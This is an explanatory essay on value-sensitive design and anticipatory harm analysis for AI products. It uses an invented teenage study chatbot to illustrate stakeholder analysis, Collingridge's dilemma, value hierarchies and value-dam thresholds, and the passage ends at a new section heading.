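# Value-sensitive design and early harm analysis for AI product ideas

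## What is decided at the ideation stage, and why look for harms then?

Value-sensitive design, begun by Batya Friedman and colleagues in the 1990s, is a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of a technology. Designers work out whom the technology will affect, what those people value, and how the design could serve or damage those values. Values here are what a person or group considers important in life. The method focuses on those with moral importance, such as privacy, autonomy or fairness, so a customer's taste in colours would not normally count.

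The method is a form of anticipatory harm analysis, which is any structured attempt to identify the harms a technology could cause before anyone builds or releases it. For AI products, a growing number of researchers want this analysis to start at the ideation stage, when a team generates and compares product ideas before choosing one to build. A product idea is a short description of what an AI product would do, for whom, and with what data.

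Value-sensitive design, anticipatory ethics and impact assessment are closely related and differ mainly in what they produce. In value-sensitive design, as Pang and Reinecke (2023) outline it in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, designers identify the people a system affects, then the values in conflict, and then search for a different design. Anticipatory ethics is moral philosophy about emerging technologies. Its practitioners ask which moral questions would arise if a technology developed in one direction or another, and they produce an argument, which may never reach a design team. An impact assessment is a documented review of a particular system or project, usually for a manager, a client or a regulator. It records expected effects and the measures against them, so it needs something fairly definite to assess. In practice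 the methods can overlap, and a team can use the tools of value-sensitive design inside an impact assessment.

### What a product idea already settles

The study companion is an invented product idea, a chatbot meant to help 13- to 17-year-olds understand and finish their schoolwork. Pupils would use it on their own phones and laptops, at school and at home. Their schools would pay a yearly fee for each pupil. The chatbot would use the pupils' messages, the homework they upload and a stored history of their earlier conversations.

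Those few lines contain most of the decisions that matter, although a team may notice only one or two of them. The team has picked one problem (pupils get stuck and have nobody to ask) rather than another, such as teachers having no time to mark. It has picked pupils as its users, but the product will also affect teachers, parents and classmates who don't use it. The school pays for the product, so the company has a financial reason to side with the school if pupils want privacy and the school wants reports. Because the chatbot is meant to remember, the company will hold whatever a fifteen-year-old types, including personal messages that have nothing to do with chemistry. The team still has to decide whether the chatbot gives answers or hints, and what counts as success. If it measures success by minutes of use, later improvements will tend to lengthen conversations, which they might not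 do if it used results in tests that pupils sit without the chatbot.

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures of AI products to early choices about what a design should do, whose needs matter and which risks are acceptable. One of its illustrations, given without data, is close to the study companion. It describes educational AI that its makers meant to be helpful but that quietly undermines students' autonomy. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that some responsible AI researchers worry that certain ethical problems come from how a team has formulated the problem, so refining the finished system cannot remove them. They also worry that some technical repairs, such as "de-biasing" a model, may even amplify the bias.

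The title of that paper comes from the designer and researcher Bill Buxton, who separated getting the right design from getting the design right in *Sketching User Experiences* (2007). The first means sketching many different possible products, comparing them side by side and discarding most of them. The second means refining the chosen product through prototypes until it works well. A team can refine a product very well and still have chosen the wrong one. For example, a study companion with perfect grammar, fast replies and no factual errors may be the wrong thing to give a fourteen-year-old.

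Many companies barely have an ideation stage in this sense. In *The Role of Design*, a chapter on O'Reilly's site, Buxton writes that in his experience someone decides the company needs a product that will do "X", and an engineering team starts building it. Jung and colleagues find the same habit in AI work. User experience specialists often join after the decision about what to make, and data science textbooks start from a problem already formulated, so students seldom learn to think of a hundred possible products and then pick one. Jung and colleagues also cite a failure rate of about 85% for AI initiatives. This is a reason to choose ideas more carefully, but it is hardly evidence about harm, because it combines projects that did ethical damage with those that cost too much, performed too badly or met no need.

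### Collingridge's dilemma

An obvious objection to looking for harms this early is that nothing yet exists to examine. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, gave the objection its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He noted that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, someone must know that the effects exist or will exist, and it must be possible to change the technology. These two conditions are seldom met at the same time. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him as saying, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

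His example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious and the car was almost immovable. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, rebuilt the reasoning as a formal argument:

1. One tries to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold.
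2. Early prediction fails, because it is unreliable.
3. Late reaction fails, because the technology has become rigid.
4. Therefore the attempt at control fails either way.

The rigidity in step 3 has more than one source. Technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many. According to the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions also adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it then obstruct efforts to control it.

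If step 2 were true in its strongest form, harm analysis at the ideation stage would be a waste of time. Collingridge more or less accepted this. He thought prediction was hopeless for new technologies and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the companion strategies: keep several options open, prefer options with low fixed costs, and choose technologies whose performance suffers little from error.

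Croy replies persuasively that making a technology easy to correct costs money, so a developer must decide how much to spend on it. That decision requires predicting how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, so Collingridge cannot reject prediction and keep his advice. Croy also denies that a team must be either wholly ignorant or too late. Nobody could foresee the effects of the car in 1908, but the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast because ordinary cars had been on the roads for most of a century. Genus and Stirling find an early form of this idea in Collingridge's own view that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the particular technology.

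The study companion is much more like the electric car. Homework software, chatbots and social apps for teenagers all have a history that a team can study before writing any code. So Step 2 is false as a general claim about AI product ideas, though it may hold for particular effects of a particular product.

### Is late change still expensive?

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues repeat a common argument for early work, that redesign becomes difficult once technical commitments are settled. In 2026 this stopped being generally true of code, which is a newer challenge to step 3.

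In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from one programming language to another. About 64 AI agents at a time ported its 535,496 lines in 11 days, for around $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and writes that until very recently the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for such a project. He is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used. But an outside company, Prisma, has since launched a public beta service on the new version.

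GitHub did something similar when it ported the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the port produced more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, through 128 separately submitted changes with human review, while the company kept releasing new versions. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the AI cost around $120,000 and the lead engineer spent roughly three weeks on the work. That engineer, Toub, concludes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents.

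Sumner wanted the port to change Bun's behaviour as little as possible, and he could tell when the agents had succeeded because Bun came with a test suite of more than a million checks. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, lists the conditions for repeating this: a motivated engineer who knows the code well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend on AI without knowing how well it will work. Engineer's Codex adds that a rewrite suits agents because the old program serves as the specification, whereas a new product has no such standard. In Buxton's terms, these teams got the design right a second time. A faithful port would preserve any harm that lies in the product idea. For example, if the trouble with the study companion is that it remembers teenagers' conversations, the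 ported version will remember them too.

That answer is incomplete, because agents also build new things with little human effort. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who directed agents for five months and ended with about a million lines of code, having started with no human-written code. A team that regrets its product can now write a different one more easily. The effort of programming is therefore now a weak reason to look for harms early.

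Being able to write code quickly also helps with the other side of the dilemma, because a team can build several throwaway versions of an idea and watch people use them before it commits. Engineer's Codex recommends such experiments. They can expose problems that appear within days among a handful of users, but they may miss those that emerge only after a year of use by half a million pupils.

### What cheap code does not undo

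Late changes are still hard to make once people have come to rely on a product. A pupil who has done two years of homework with the study companion may have stopped taking notes or asking classmates for help, and a new release will not undo those two years. Some pupils will also have grown attached to the companion, so they will feel a sensible correction, such as shortening its memory, as a loss.

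Contracts also make a product harder to change. A school that has signed for three years has a claim to the features in the agreement, and it may have closed its homework club because it expected to have them. The company cannot change the school's budget, even though it can rewrite its program in two weeks.

Collecting data is often hard to undo, even though deleting a database takes minutes. Deletion does not remove a copy that somebody has exported, or erase the conclusion that a parent or teacher has already drawn from reading a conversation. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* that data and inferences about a person can travel from one context to another without that person's knowledge, even after the original dataset or system is no longer in use.

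Public announcements also commit a company to a feature. Once its director has told investors and newspapers that the study companion "never forgets a pupil", removing its memory means admitting a mistake in public, and people inside the company will find reasons to wait. Unlike the cost of the rewrites, the size of these obstacles is a matter of judgement, because nobody is billed for them.

Following Collingridge's advice, the team could make mistakes easier to correct by offering yearly contracts, keeping memory off until a pupil turns it on, and running a trial in two schools before any announcement. Croy's objection also applies, because each of these measures would reduce revenue or slow the project, and the team can judge whether that is worthwhile only if it has some idea of what might go wrong.

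### Naming what might go wrong

A risk is a possible harm, a harm is damage that has occurred, and an incident is a recorded event in which an AI system led to harm. For example, there is a risk that the study companion might give dangerous advice to a distressed pupil. If a pupil follows the advice and suffers, that is a harm, and it becomes an incident when someone records it, though many harms are never recorded. A downstream effect is a consequence that appears only after release, through wide use, changed behaviour, misuse, or interaction with other systems and institutions.

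The classification by Shelby and colleagues is a good starting point for identifying kinds of harm. They define harms from algorithmic systems as adverse lived experiences that result from a system's operation in the world. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, coded every harm described there, and grouped the codes over repeated rounds into five types.

| Type of harm | What happens | Sub-types | Example from the review |
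|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reproduces unjust beliefs about social groups | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural facts | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups | Loss of opportunity; economic loss | A recruitment tool ranks men's résumés above others |
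| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Alienation; extra labour; loss of the service or its benefits | Speech recognition gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and agency | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violation | A man uses an app to interfere with his former partner's car |
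| Societal | A system destabilises social systems or deepens inequality | Harms to information, culture, politics and civic life, the economy, and the environment | Automated accounts create the illusion of mass agreement |

A single product can cause several of these harms at once, and the types overlap. Shelby and colleagues included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" among their search terms because those ideas already dominated the field, so both were likely to come out as major types. They finished coding in July 2022, some months before chatbots became widely used. Their review lists emotional manipulation as one source of diminished well-being, but it has no separate heading for a teenager's dependence on a chatbot that remembers her. The researchers warn that a taxonomy can draw attention away from whatever it leaves out.

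Whatever its type, a harm can arise at three layers: in the system's capability, in its interaction with people, or in its effects on society. If the study companion explains a chemical reaction wrongly, the harm arises from its capability, and an examiner could find the fault without involving any pupils. If every explanation is correct but a pupil copies them all and learns nothing, the harm arises in the interaction, and testing the model's chemistry will not reveal it. If thousands of schools then cut their human tutors because the chatbot seems to do the job, the harm arises at the level of society, and this could happen even if every conversation is satisfactory. Shelby and colleagues write that societal harms often occur downstream and need not come from any one incident or faulty behaviour.

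At the ideation stage, a team can assess some of these layers much better than others. The language model it would use for the study companion probably exists already, so the team can test the model's chemistry in an afternoon. Watching twenty pupils use a rough prototype takes a few weeks and shows something of how they interact with it, but little about habits that form over a year. The team can't yet test the effect on tutors' jobs, so it has to reason from what happened with earlier products.

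## How does value-sensitive design find the people and values at stake?

Batya Friedman, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, developed value-sensitive design with colleagues including the psychologist Peter Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning. Other researchers had already examined single values in computing, such as privacy or freedom from bias. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning argued that the field still lacked a general framework for handling values in design.

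One of their early projects concerned cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser to recognise her later. According to figures they cite from 2000, 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors so nor sought their consent, while 88% of users wanted sites to ask. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others began with the concept of informed consent and turned to the browser afterwards. Drawing partly on the ethics of research with human subjects, they settled on five criteria:

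- **Disclosure:** the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms she can reasonably expect.
- **Comprehension:** she interprets that information correctly.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody controls or coerces her choice.
- **Competence:** she has the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent.
- **Agreement:** she has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

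In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten used such criteria to judge five years of changes to Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, starting in 1995. The browsers had improved, but six problems remained. For example, in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user.

The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie. Evaluations during this work led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. If a browser interrupts people about every trivial cookie, they start to accept or decline by rote and give no real thought to the one that matters.

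The method therefore changed both the browser and the team's idea of consent. A team that had only added a pop-up question could have formally met the first five criteria but undermined them in practice. Friedman and colleagues present the project as a proof of concept and give no figures on whether people made better decisions with the new browser.

### The three investigations

The cookie project contained all three kinds of work that make up the method, which its developers call conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

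A conceptual investigation is mostly reading and reasoning. The team starts with a product idea and what philosophers and other scholars have written about the values involved. It then lists whom the product would affect and how, identifies and defines the values at stake, and gives a first account of where those values conflict.

In an empirical investigation, the team studies people through interviews, surveys, experiments, observation or any other social science method. The team learns how people understand a value, which values they put first when some conflict, and whether they behave as they say they do. It can later use the same methods to judge whether a design has worked.

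A technical investigation focuses on the technology itself and has two forms. The team can examine existing products to see which values their features support or hinder. For instance, some video systems that connect offices blur colleagues, which favours privacy, while others show them clearly, which favours awareness of who is in. The team can also build something new to support the values it has identified.

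A team can do all three at the ideation stage, without a product. For the study companion, it could examine what existing homework chatbots store by default and whether a pupil can delete it. It could also show pupils a rough mock-up. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes a project on the security of implanted heart devices in which researchers showed patients models of possible solutions. These included a bracelet printed with the device's password and a tattoo of the password in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. The researchers kept the models crude so that the designs would look easy to change, and they dropped approaches that patients found objectionable.

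The three investigations have no fixed order, and a team should expect to repeat them. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes a typical case in which a team tests a first prototype with people, discovers a value conflict it had missed, and returns to the conceptual investigation.

In practice, the boundaries between the investigations are often unclear. Van Grondelle, Smit and colleagues (2026), in *Practitioner-oriented Conceptualization of the three VSD Investigation Types*, see this as an obstacle for design professionals. Other papers draw the boundaries in different places. *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* starts translating values into requirements in the conceptual investigation, while Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, treat this translation as technical work. In their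 example of a psychotherapy chatbot, Cociancig and Heuer also place interviews with users in the conceptual investigation. How each task is labelled matters less than whether somebody has reasoned about the values, spoken to the people and examined the technology.

### From the team's own values to a list of people

In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues set out working steps but warn that no checklist will be enough. A team may start from the value, technology or group of people that is central to its work.

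Early on, the team writes down the values the project has publicly committed to and, separately, its members' own backgrounds and convictions. The two can differ. In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, Borning, Friedman and Kahn describe UrbanSim, a computer model of how a city develops over 20 years or more, meant to help citizens and local governments make decisions about transport and land use. Its designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had promised to treat environmental values and others, such as economic development, even-handedly. The designers therefore set up periodic reviews to check that they were keeping the promise.

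The study companion's team might commit the project to pupils' learning and privacy. It might then note that two members used to teach, none has worked as a private tutor, and all of them liked school. The last fact matters because people who liked school may assume that a pupil wants to understand her homework when she mainly wants to finish it.

Next, the team lists the direct stakeholders, who use the system, and the indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. Indirect stakeholders are usually harder to identify, and design teams have often overlooked them. In one project on a phone app for bus passengers, the analysis identified drivers as an important group. In another project, on apps that let parents monitor their teenagers' phones, researchers asked participants to take the role of a parent who uses such an app, and then of a parent whose child is friends with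 a monitored teenager. The second family has not installed the app, but it may still capture what their child writes.

Friedman and colleagues advise teams to list as many indirect groups as they can, then give priority to groups that the system affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue arises, and to large groups that it affects somewhat. The team should be able to give a reason for including or leaving out each group.

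### From harms and benefits to values

For each group, the team lists possible benefits and harms, then asks which values they involve. Sometimes the answer is obvious, as with an invasion of privacy. In other cases, one effect involves several values. The survey's example is companionship with a robot, which affects psychological welfare but also raises questions of accountability, identity and whether the robot counts as a moral person.

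The table shows a first attempt for the study companion.

| Who | Relation to the product | Possible benefit | Possible harm | Values at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who use it | Direct | Help at any hour, without the embarrassment of asking in class | They copy answers and learn less; other people read what they wrote when upset | Learning, autonomy, privacy, welfare |
| Classmates named in conversations | Indirect | A friend may get sensible advice about a quarrel | The company stores claims about their health, family or behaviour that they cannot see or correct | Privacy, informed consent |
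| Parents | Indirect, or direct if they get an account | Fewer arguments over homework | They stop noticing where a child struggles, or start reading her private messages | Trust, the child's safety, family relationships |
| Teachers | Indirect, or direct if they read reports | Fewer routine questions | They cannot tell whose work they are marking; alerts about pupils reach them at night | Accountability, fairness, professional judgement |
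| Human tutors and homework-club staff | Indirect | More time for difficult problems | They lose paid work, and pupils lose an adult who might notice trouble at home | Livelihood, welfare |
| Pupils who do not use it | Indirect | Teachers may have more time for them | Teachers set harder homework because they assume that everyone has help | Fairness, universal usability |
| School counsellors | Indirect, or direct if they receive alerts | They hear sooner about a pupil in danger | False alarms take up their time, or a pupil confides in the chatbot and never comes to them | Welfare, accountability |

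A list of users would include only the group in the first row. The other groups have no account and will not appear in the company's usage data, so the team is unlikely to come across them later.

One person can belong to several rows. A pupil is a direct stakeholder in her own conversations and an indirect one in her friend's. Similarly, a planner who used UrbanSim might also live in the city he was planning. The pupil may want the companion to remember everything she says about her friends but nothing they say about her. The team's decisions can also move people between categories. For example, if the team adds weekly reports, teachers become users and may acquire a duty to act on what they read.

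The classmates deserve early attention under the survey's rule of priority because the possible harm to them is serious and raises a moral issue, and because they have had no chance to agree or refuse. Tutors may be fewer, but some could lose most of their income.

Teams can also work from a ready-made list of values. Cociancig and Heuer give 13 entries for the list from the method's developers. Privacy, autonomy, identity and informed consent concern a person's control over their own life, while trust, courtesy and accountability concern how people deal with each other. Universal usability and freedom from bias concern whether a system serves everyone equally well. The other four are welfare, property, calmness and care for the environment. The list can help justify the work in a company that has never discussed values, but Friedman and colleagues admit that it is incomplete and that people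 can misuse it to favour the listed values over others. It leaves out learning, which is the purpose of a study companion. Critics also dispute the list's moral basis.

### Definitions, tensions and interviews

The team then writes a working definition of each important value, usually a few sentences long. The definition can change what the team looks for. A report on computer security defined trust as the expectation that a system will perform correctly, safely and reliably. Friedman, Kahn and a colleague defined it as a relation between people, in which we trust others when they could harm us and we believe they will not. A study companion that never breaks down would satisfy the first definition. Under the second, the team must also ask whether pupils are right to believe the company will not use their conversations against them.

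The definition of privacy matters just as much. In a study of cameras in a public square, Friedman and others treated privacy as a person's claim to determine what information about herself reaches others. By that definition, a classmate loses some privacy when a friend types her secret into the chatbot. If the team had defined privacy as the security of users' accounts, it would have had no reason to consider her.

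After defining the values, the team looks for value tensions, which arise when a design choice that serves one value or group damages another. For example, a pupil's privacy conflicts with her parents' wish to keep her safe. A tension can also exist within one person, such as a pupil who wants both to understand the chemistry and to be in bed by ten. The survey recommends treating most tensions as limits on the design, because framing them as a choice between two values can hide workable solutions.

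Interviews let the team check all this against what people think. Direct questions such as "What is privacy?" often yield little, because people have ideas they cannot easily put into words. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking whether a given feature would be "all right or not all right" in a concrete situation, and then why. In their hypothetical example, an older person objects to video monitoring in her home. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she mentions a new friend she would like to keep to herself. The first answer reveals a tension between her family's concern and her control over information, and the second shows what privacy means to her.

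Interviewers can also vary one detail at a time. Researchers studying public records asked people how comfortable they would be if others could search the records by state, then by city, by neighbourhood and by home address. An interviewer could ask a pupil whether her teacher may see which subjects she asked about, then how many questions she asked, then the questions themselves, and finally a message about a friend. Knowing where she objects is more useful to a designer than a general statement that privacy is important.

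Power affects what people say in these conversations. Pupils may not speak freely if a teacher conducts the interview or sits in the room, because they depend on the school that pays for the product. Where people cannot represent their own interests, the survey recommends finding representatives from their group or, failing that, advocates.

### The Envisioning Cards

Friedman and colleagues also turned the method into a kit for industry and teaching, the Envisioning Cards, published in 2011. Each of the 32 cards has a title and picture on one side and a theme and short design activity on the other. The cards fall under four headings, and a team working on the study companion might use them as follows.

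**Stakeholders.** With the card "Changing Hands", the team could consider a phone that passes to a younger brother, or a sale of the company that gives a new owner thousands of teenagers' conversations.

**Time.** Under "Reappropriation", the team could consider uses it never planned. For example, a pupil who first used the chatbot for algebra in September may be using it by January to talk about her parents' divorce at one in the morning.

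"Perceptions of a Value" is a reminder that people use the same word for a value but mean different things by it. A father may think his daughter has privacy as long as strangers cannot read her messages, while she is mainly worried about him reading them.

**Pervasiveness.** The team imagines that nearly everyone has the product. Under "Political Realities", the team might ask what would happen if an education ministry wanted the conversation records from every school in the country.

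Designers have used the cards to generate ideas, criticise proposals and help people without design training take part in a project. In one professional workshop, participants used them to anticipate the harms of "persuasion profiling", which means recording which kinds of argument work on a particular person. The survey reports these uses but does not measure whether teams found more with the cards than without them. Their main advantage at the ideation stage is probably that they take an afternoon and require no prototype.

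### How often do projects do all of this?

In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) reviewed the academic literature from 1996 to 2016. Of the 219 papers they could read, 106 carried out none of the three investigations, 63 only conceptualised values, and 33 contributed techniques or extensions of the method. Only 17 (about 8%) developed a technology using all three investigations.

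The newer review by Cociancig and Heuer covers AI and looks more encouraging. Of 37 studies, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 (57%) carried out all three investigations. Much of the difference comes from how the reviewers counted. Cociancig and Heuer had excluded 155 papers that applied no investigation, as well as papers that modified the method. A rough equivalent for the older review would be 17 out of 80, or 21%. Projects that carry out all three investigations may have become more common, but the two reviews' filters differ too much to establish a trend.

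Only four of the 17 older projects and one of the 37 AI studies reported going back to an earlier investigation. Some teams may have repeated steps without reporting it, but the figures are still surprisingly low for projects that chose a method built around repetition.

Stakeholder analysis is also weaker than its central place in the method suggests. Winkler and Spiekermann found a specific or reproducible procedure for identifying stakeholders in only three of the 17 projects. One team brainstormed, one combined a literature review with interviews, and one sorted people by how they would interact with the system. The AI studies rarely explain how they identified stakeholders either. None of them addressed universal usability, the value most relevant to pupils who cannot use the study companion, and only one mentioned generative AI, the technology the companion would run on. Both reviews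 cover published research, so they do not measure how often product teams in companies use the method.

A team that stops at the conceptual investigation misses the chance to find errors in its list of stakeholders. Many of the older projects used only broad stakeholder groups, and Winkler and Spiekermann warn that a team can then accidentally leave people out and damage their values. For example, the group "parents" includes both a mother who helps with homework every evening and a father whom a court has barred from contacting his child. A parent account would have very different consequences for the two families.

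The team also keeps its first definitions, even if they fit badly. Friedman and Felten's team would have missed their sixth criterion for consent, because the problem of distraction emerged only when they evaluated working designs. Without a technical investigation, a team also doesn't learn whether it can keep its promises. It may define privacy to include a pupil's right to have the companion forget a conversation, and only later discover that the system has already copied the conversation's contents into a summary of her interests.

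Winkler and Spiekermann suggest that if time is short, empirical work should at least follow the conceptual work and come before the technical investigation. The table for the study companion needs this empirical work because it comes from conceptual work alone, and no pupil, parent or tutor has corrected it. A dozen interviews could show, for example, that pupils fear an older sister with the laptop password more than they fear any teacher, but would not settle every row.

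## How are conflicting values turned into design requirements for an AI system?

Engineers cannot directly build or test for a value like "autonomy", so the team has to translate the values at stake in the study companion into design requirements, which are specific, checkable properties that the system must have. Most of the technical work in the AI studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed involved this translation, but few researchers described how they did it. Two of the researchers, writing about news recommendation, conceded that "usually more than one translation is possible".

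In 2013, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed the value hierarchy, a way of writing down how values are translated into design requirements so that other people can check the translation. Values are at the top, as the most general statements of what is good. Norms come next and express what it means to respect or pursue a value in a particular setting. Design requirements are at the bottom. According to Delft Design for Values (2018), one of his examples was a chicken husbandry system, where a value such as animal welfare would have to be translated into something like a minimum floor area for each hen.

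### From autonomy to a checkable requirement

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes conceptualisation from specification. Conceptualisation defines a value, largely independently of any product. Specification then turns that value into norms and requirements for one product.

His example is a health app, where different definitions of privacy lead to different designs. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a time. If privacy means control, the app needs a database that tracks what each user has agreed to share, and a screen where users can change their choices. A third conception, contextual integrity, holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting. People expect their doctor, but not their employer, to see their medical data, so the designers must establish such norms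 beforehand and build them into the data flows.

For the study companion, a chain from autonomy to a requirement might look like this.

| Level | What the team writes | What someone could object |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy: a pupil directs her own schoolwork and forms her own answers | A sixteen-year-old who asks for an answer and gets a riddle is not directing anything |
| Norm | The companion leaves the reasoning to the pupil until she chooses otherwise | On marked homework, a teacher may think she should not have that choice |
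| Requirement | The first reply to a homework question gives a hint and no final answer, and a button offers the full solution. In a test with 500 questions, at least 490 first replies comply and the button appears every time | Ten failures may be too many, and a "hint" that contains every step except the last would pass |

None of these steps follows logically from the one above it. Another team could also start with autonomy, define it as getting the help one asks for, and end up with a chatbot that answers immediately. The hierarchy records these choices, so a teacher who dislikes the product can point to the line she disagrees with, but it cannot show which team is right.

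Each norm has to be an appropriate response to the value, and together the norms have to be a sufficient one. The norm in the table is probably appropriate but not sufficient. A companion could leave all the reasoning to the pupil and still urge her to keep chatting at midnight, which would interfere with her control over her evening. Autonomy therefore needs further norms, each with its own requirements.

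A team can also move up the hierarchy by taking a requirement and asking why it exists. This is useful at the ideation stage because people often propose ideas as features. For example, someone might propose that the companion store every conversation for a year. If the reason is to let explanations build on what a pupil already knows, the underlying value is learning, and a short record of topics might serve it equally well. If the reason is to make it harder for pupils to switch to a competitor, the feature serves the company, and the team should stop presenting it as a benefit to pupils.

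Meeting a requirement does not guarantee the value it is meant to serve. A pupil who presses the solution button every time will copy as much as before, even though the companion passes its test. Van de Poel therefore wants designers to try out prototypes to see whether proper use realises the intended value and what happens when people use the product in unexpected ways.

### When two values conflict

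Some conflicts would remain even if everyone agreed on what matters. Van de Poel's example is a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy, but reducing the weight makes it harder to include airbags and anti-lock brakes. The study companion has a similar conflict between privacy and safety when a pupil writes at night that she wants to hurt herself. He describes four ways to handle such a conflict:

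- **Optimising** puts the values on a common scale, as cost-benefit analysis does, and picks the design with the best total. The team would need an exchange rate between a breach of privacy and a missed emergency.
- **Satisficing** sets a minimum for each value and accepts a design that meets them all. The companion might have to recognise 95 of 100 scripted emergencies and wrongly flag no more than one ordinary conversation in a thousand.
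- **Respecification** looks for another adequate reading of a value. An alert to the school counsellor always violates privacy as secrecy. It may respect privacy as contextual integrity if pupils already expect counsellors to hear about serious danger.
- **Innovation** looks for a new design that avoids the conflict. For example, the companion could help the pupil contact a helpline herself.

Respecification is the easiest method to abuse, because a team can make a conflict disappear by choosing a weaker definition of the inconvenient value. Van de Poel requires the new definition to respect the underlying value, but people can also disagree about whether it does.

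Conflicts between people need different treatment. Stakeholders may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means, or which requirement follows from it. The father and daughter mean different things by privacy, so debating its importance would not resolve their disagreement.

People can also agree on a requirement for different reasons. Van de Poel calls this an overlapping consensus, a term he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. A teacher may support hints because pupils learn more from them, and a parent because they make cheating slower. The team does not have to decide which reason is better. Negotiation can also produce agreement, but van de Poel warns that the result may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect people with little influence. In this case, the school pays for the product, while classmates who appear in the conversations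 have no part in the negotiation.

### Value dams and flows

When stakeholders disagree about particular features, a team can sort the features into value dams and value flows, a technique that Van de Poel credits to a 2007 paper by Miller and colleagues. A dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and the team should avoid it even if few people object. A flow is a feature that most stakeholders want, and the team should usually include it. The rule deliberately gives strong objections more weight than mild support, so the team should avoid a feature that would seriously harm ten people even if ninety others would mildly enjoy it.

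The team still has to decide how many people must object to a feature for it to count as a dam. Suppose it surveys 100 pupils, 50 parents and 50 teachers about five possible features, and counts a feature as a flow if at least half of all respondents want it. The figures below are invented.

| Feature | Strongly object | Want it | Result if 5% make a dam | Result if 10% make a dam | Result if 20% make a dam |
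|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints before answers | 8 (4%) | 130 (65%) | Include | Include | Include |
| Memory of earlier conversations | 14 (7%) | 124 (62%) | Drop | Include | Include |
| Alert to a counsellor when a pupil seems in danger | 22 (11%) | 116 (58%) | Drop | Drop | Include |
| Weekly list of topics for parents | 36 (18%) | 90 (45%) | Drop | Drop | Undecided |
| Teachers can read conversations | 64 (32%) | 50 (25%) | Drop | Drop | Drop |

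The strictest threshold keeps one of the five features, while the loosest keeps three and leaves one question open, even though people's views are the same in both cases. A team that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can keep almost any feature it likes, so teams should set the threshold beforehand and give a reason for it.

The result depends on the mix of respondents as much as on the threshold. Suppose 20 of the 22 people who object to alerts are pupils and two are parents, and adults are keener on alerts than pupils. If the team had surveyed 50 pupils, 75 parents and 75 teachers, with opinions within each group unchanged, it would have counted only 13 objectors, or 6.5%. At the 10% threshold, the alert would have moved from "drop" to "include".

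The team could avoid this by counting each group separately and dropping any feature that more than 10% of any group strongly opposes. The alert would then fail in both surveys, because 20% of pupils object. But this rule gives great power to members of small groups. If the team also asked four counsellors, a single objector would be 25% of them and could block a feature alone.

The technique also treats leaving a feature out as the safe choice. That is reasonable for a feature that lets teachers read conversations, but without alerts, nobody may learn that a pupil is in danger. It is therefore better to treat a dam as a reason to go back and ask the objectors what they fear. If most of the 20 pupils are afraid that their parents will find out, the team can ask about a different feature, an alert that only the counsellor sees.

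### What changes when the system learns

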